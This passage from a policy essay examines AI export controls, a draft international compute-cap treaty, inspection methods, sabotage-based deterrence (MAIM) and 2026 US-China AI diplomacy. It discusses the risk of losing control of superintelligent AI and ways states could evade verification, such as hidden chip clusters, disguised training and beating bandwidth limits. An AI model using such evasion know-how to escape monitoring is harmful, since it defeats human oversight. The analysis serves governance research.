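The chip controls do not restrict the United States. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Commerce Department's announcement of the November rule, calls the country "the global leader" in the technology and promises to promote its adoption around the world. The controls are a kind of non-proliferation, but without the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accepted limits in return for something. China did not agree to any limits, and no American law caps how much computing an American company may use to train a model.

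The controls may well delay any Chinese military effort to use frontier models. Like other forms of non-proliferation, they do not stop a developer from losing control of its own model. A lead over China could in theory let American companies slow down and test their models more carefully, but these companies also compete with one another, and the controls do not reduce that competition.

Export controls weaken one part of the pessimistic argument. Nobody can compel a great power to give up AI, but the United States and its allies have limited China's access to computing without its consent. This method depends on a few suppliers being in friendly countries, so nobody could use it the same way against the United States.

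Some of this machinery would be useful for an agreement. Licences and sales records show where many of the chips went, and location checks could keep those records up to date. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits that bound both countries. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control suggests another benefit. In the earlier numerical example, a rival had a 20% chance of completing its weapon in each period, and a 10% chance of detection was too low to make a deal work. If controls cut the 20% to 10% and everything else stays the same, what the rival risks by cheating is worth 0.513 and what it stands to gain is 0.44, so the deal works without better detection. (The benefit shrinks if slower progress also leaves the rival worse off when a deal collapses, because that makes the finished weapon more valuable by comparison.)

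However, the model's example restrains only one side. China would also want proof that American companies were obeying any limit, and the controls don't provide it. They may also make the United States less interested in a deal, since a country that expects to stay ahead has less reason to stop.

Export controls have also damaged trust in tools that an agreement might use, such as location checks on chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. China might accept a location check that both countries designed, but one that began as an American enforcement measure looks like spying. Smuggling would also make it harder for China to declare its chips under a treaty, because it would have to reveal who had bought the smuggled ones and perhaps how. Epoch AI's central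 estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

A promise to lift the controls would not be very convincing either. The United States banned exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and approved a much better chip in December. Chinese officials could reasonably expect this president or the next to change the rules again, which gives them a reason to keep building their own supply chain even if they get an agreement.

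Chan's testimony suggests that China might still accept a limit on the most capable models. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers are less interested in AI that matches people at everything than in using AI throughout the economy. If he is right, a cap on the largest training runs would interfere less with the Chinese government's plans than with those of American companies, provided China could still buy or make enough chips to run smaller models.

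An agreement would be easier to police while nearly all advanced chips come from TSMC and a few memory makers. Once China can make large numbers of good chips with its own chipmaking equipment, inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Epoch AI does not expect China to reach that point before 2030, but export controls give it a strong reason to do so sooner.

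## Proposals to limit the training of the most capable models

American export controls restrict the computing power that China can buy but leave American companies free to train whatever they like. Some researchers want an agreement that would limit both countries. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained an early draft, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. They wanted a text to be ready in case leaders became alarmed enough to use it.

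The draft forbids building superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also forbids anything that materially advances towards superintelligence. Nobody can confidently predict before training whether a model will have that ability, so the draft limits things that inspectors can count, mainly computation and chips.

### What the draft agreement forbids

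A developer could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would have to show its code and data to an international technical body and use only training methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The technical body could tighten these limits immediately in an emergency, but the tighter limits would need the approval of both the United States and China to last beyond thirty days.

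The cap of 10²⁴ is low, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. The European Union's AI law places extra duties on developers of models above 10²⁵, and California's does so above 10²⁶, but neither forbids such models. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and they think too high a cap could be fatal. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below what its members already had, so navies had to scrap dozens of large warships.

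To enforce the list of approved methods, inspectors would have to read the code above 10²² as well as measure how much computing a site did. Chinese inspectors would learn how American companies train their models, and American inspectors would learn how Chinese companies train theirs, which brings back the transparency–security trade-off. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember useful ideas from the code.

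### Sixteen chips

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, would have to keep them in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Each country would have 120 days to register its larger clusters, listing the chips' locations and, if possible, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

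The number 16 follows from the cap of 10²⁴ operations on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips are idle much of the time until data reaches them, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a realistic figure. At that rate, 16 chips do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and reach the cap in 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume less idle time and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

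The table extends the five-year calculation to larger clusters and adds how hard Scher and colleagues think each would be to find.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in one year | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 × 10²³ | Legal without monitoring |
| 100 | 10 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Unclear |
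| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Easy |

A state could therefore break the cap within a month using 1,000 hidden chips, which would cost roughly $31 million. China could get that many without much difficulty, since smugglers had already delivered several hundred thousand there by the end of 2025.

But the agreement can still work despite some cheating if the cap is far enough below the dangerous level. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by common estimates and caused no catastrophe. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than a year to do that much computation. A state would have to hide about 80,000 chips, along with their electricity supply, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

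### Better training methods and the ban on research

That safety margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. The rate may be higher now that AI writes much of the code at AI companies. The price of running a finished model is a separate measure. It also depends on cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, and a fall in it would not help anyone train a forbidden model on fewer chips.

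If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, then in three years a developer could match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP models with 10²⁴ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen chips could do that in 67 days instead of five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. Governments could keep lowering the limits in response, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.

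Scher and colleagues propose restricting AI research. Scientists could still build narrow applications, but could not look for better ways to train general models or for ways to defeat inspections. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people and protect any who reported violations.

Control of research is the least convincing part of the draft. Training a frontier model takes a building full of chips, but a researcher can test a new method on a few chips that nobody monitors. Counting researchers will also be less useful as AI systems do more of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of possible inspection methods, suggests recording what such systems do and letting a trusted inspector read the records. That would help at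 a declared laboratory, but a secret one could avoid keeping records.

Limits on research can be useful even if they are imperfect. If they slowed improvement in training efficiency from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, then three years from now sixteen chips would still need about a year and a half to train a model that matches one trained today with 10²⁴ operations.

### How inspectors could check

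No single method would catch every kind of cheating, so the proposals combine several.

| Method | What it could catch | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers, with monitoring of chip factories | New chips that disappear after production | Chips sold or smuggled earlier | Possible now, with access to factories |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing | Exists |
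| Inspectors and cameras | Chips that someone moves or rewires | Training disguised as permitted work | Exists for nuclear sites |
| Rerunning declared work | False reports of what the chips did | Work on undeclared chips | No rival states have tried it |
| Slow connections between chips | Large training runs on chips meant for running models | Training methods that need little communication | Possible now, but new methods could defeat it |
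| Checks built into chips | Forbidden uses, with no inspector present | Older chips without the feature | Strong versions do not exist yet |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Small, loyal teams | Within a year |

In rerunning, the operator keeps a record of everything its chips did, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of the work on computers they trust. If the operator lied about 1% of the pieces and inspectors repeat 300, the chance that they miss every lie is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspectors could therefore check a very large data centre by repeating a tiny part of its work, provided they knew about all its chips.

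Inspectors could connect chips with cables that are fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train one. This works because chips training a model together have to exchange results constantly, while chips running a finished model communicate much less. The distinction between training and running a model is becoming less sharp, because developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt tasks and scoring the results, and these attempts look much like ordinary use.

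Chips that could report their own activity would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable government trying to cheat in secret. Less secure versions might take months. By late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. The software that Nvidia announced in November 2026 verifies a chip's identity and location, which is much easier than verifying what it computes. The draft also allows for chips that the United States and China could jointly switch off remotely. China would have to be persuaded that these were safe to install, and it has already accused Nvidia of putting "backdoors" in its chips.

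*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. Governments would set up channels that a police state could not easily monitor, so that people could report violations to inspectors, and would offer asylum to those who did. Setting up such a programme is easier than getting results from it. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but well over a decade passed before a senior scientist defected and described it.

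### Models that are already public

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's cap, and anyone can download many of them. The draft allows people to keep using these models but caps further training of any existing model at 10²³ FLOP.

Nobody would monitor a cluster of 16 chips, but it could exceed that cap in about six months, or in 73 days on the assumptions of Scher and colleagues. Enforcement would then depend on someone reporting the offence.

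The greater difficulty is that the draft works only if states adopt it before anyone publishes a model that is dangerous to run. After that, Scher and colleagues concede, governments would also have to control how people use their chips to run models, which would be much more intrusive. They thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it in late 2025. The best downloadable models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a year's delay lets developers publish much more capable models, and a treaty cannot undo their publication.

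### Secret military projects and special rights for two countries

A military data centre is an obvious place to hide forbidden training. The draft allows sensitive sites to rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreigners, an exception that armies would want but that cheats could exploit. If monitoring cannot show that the chips are being used within the rules, the owner has to switch them off. Armies buy their chips from the same few factories as everyone else, so inspectors who tracked every new chip from the factory would know if an army had received any. Their main concern would then be chips made before the agreement.

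A country could also leave the agreement openly and start training on the chips it already had. In 1946 the American delegate thought a state that seized an atomic plant would need up to a year to build a bomb, but a state with working data centres could begin a training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade of warning. They prefer to keep the benefits of existing AI and rely on rivals being able to shut down a few known sites.

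The draft gives special rights to the United States and China, the two strongest countries. They would be the first members of its governing council, each with a veto over the technical body, and other countries could join only if both agreed. The council also approves surprise inspections by consensus, which could let either country block a search of its own sites. Searches are much harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a three-quarters vote to stop one.

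The United States and China would have to obey the same cap as everyone else, unlike the five nuclear powers under the NPT. But they would keep the best existing models, and countries that had trained none could not catch up while the agreement lasted. India refused to join the NPT over a similar inequality. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, since only members could buy chips. They think the agreement needs those countries, because an American halt without China would gain only about six months, and a halt by those two alone perhaps a couple of years.

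### Enforcing restraint by sabotage

If a country kept working towards superintelligence, the draft would let other members respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, then by disrupting the project themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of disruption could restrain states even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

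Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state has cause to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, because a rival with control could dominate everyone else and a loss of control would endanger everyone. The state would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. It could begin by secretly sabotaging the training, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. A government that expected this would not start the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

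This proposal reverses the pessimistic argument. Powerful states would keep their missiles and cyber weapons and use them to deter each other from building AI that is more dangerous than those weapons, so no higher authority would have to compel them. It would work only among states that can threaten one another. A small country could not deter the United States this way and would have to hope that China did.

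*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several possible futures for AI. It considers a regime of this kind a possible default but says it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects. Precedents include Allied attacks on the German atomic programme in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran. Germany was already at war, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so neither case shows that a state would sabotage a nuclear-armed equal in peacetime.

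It may also be hard to know when to attack. A training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the one before it, whereas a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable. A state could wait too long to stop the training, or act on every suspicion and start a conflict over an ordinary model. An agreed cap on training would give both sides a clearer threshold. Sabotage might also come too late because bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

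*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over an arms race, because mutual threats would slow both countries down. But it warns that defences may improve until secret sabotage and cyberattacks no longer work, which would leave a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country as the only threat. States that rely on cyberattacks would also have a reason to keep improving their models, because the models help them find weaknesses in a rival's computers.

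Whether a state would carry out the threat depends on how much it fears its rival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that powerful AI would necessarily let the United States dominate other countries, because dominance would first require making nuclear retaliation almost harmless. They still worry that China or Russia might expect American dominance and attack first. Experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. If preventive attacks are unlikely, the threat MAIM relies on will not deter much, and if they are likely, the world could be close to nuclear war.

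Patell and Guest suggest that the United States should instead reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. For example, it could make public promises that would be damaging to break, or build limits into its AI systems. But a promise made today may mean little once the United States is much stronger, and a later president may want different things. Still, if rivals already doubt that the United States could dominate them, a modest promise might be enough to stop them from attacking.

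### Would powerful states stop out of self-interest?

Fear of losing control of frontier models gives powerful states a reason to limit them that they never had with most weapons, such as tanks. Whether this fear is enough to make states accept limits depends on how it compares with their hope of beating their rivals.

Suppose each of two rival states assigns a value of 1 to being first to build a superintelligence it controls, −1 to its rival doing so, and 0 to nobody building one. Whoever builds it has a 10% chance of losing control, which both states value at −5. If the rival stops, a state can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from going ahead and 0 from stopping. If the rival goes ahead, the state can expect −0.5 from racing on equal terms and −1.4 from stopping. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint halt. Both would therefore have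 good reason to sign an agreement to halt and then cheat on it, so the agreement would need strong verification.

If losing control were valued at −10 instead of −5, going ahead alone would be worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. A state that trusted its rival to stop would stop too, even without inspections. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, so inspections would mainly serve to reassure each state that the other had stopped.

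The leading state is harder to persuade. If it has an 80% chance of being first and losing control counts as a loss of 5, racing is worth 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.04, slightly more than a joint halt. On these numbers, the United States would refuse a deal that an equal competitor would accept. It would accept if it thought losing control was more likely, or worse.

Self-interest can therefore produce a limit, but only if leaders believe the danger is large. Many AI researchers take it seriously. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. If a government put the chance of losing control at 1%, with the other values unchanged, it would stop alongside a rival without inspections only if it considered losing control about a hundred times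 as bad as winning is good. Governments also have other motives for racing, including economic growth, and the executives who advise them disagree about whether to slow down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

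### American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety, but not a cap on training. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a new round of talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials supported this partly because the talks could reveal China's advances and weaknesses. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

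Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to talk again by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls this a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the title does not indicate that negotiations on superintelligence have begun.

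*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two presidents ended the visit without a formal agreement on AI. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). Even a modest channel could be useful, and Scher and colleagues suggest starting with confidence-building measures. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and did not sign SALT I until 1972, so a channel is weak evidence that limits will follow soon.

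Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Xi's position does not prove that China would accept a cap. China has much less computing power than the United States, so it has more to gain from slowing the leader, and it has supported a ban on autonomous weapons that would forbid very few of them.

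The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean as little as the human control described in the UN experts' report. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

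### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

Other governments have asked for more, but mostly without the two countries that matter most. France issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the official text as published by the Government of the Netherlands, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

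Six countries and ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signatories promised mechanisms for shutting models down, but that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call is too weak. It has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and it requires outside testing only "where appropriate".

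Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He did not ask for a cap on training. Common tests would still be useful for setting one, since Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computing is used to train them.

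Many of the requests in Barbados were for more computing power. Participants proposed that governments, companies and charities pay for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have at least a basic supply. A cap on training could allow this, because most countries want to use AI and have no plans to train a frontier model. But their governments would have to accept foreign inspectors in the new data centres, under an agreement that gave the United States and China the final say.
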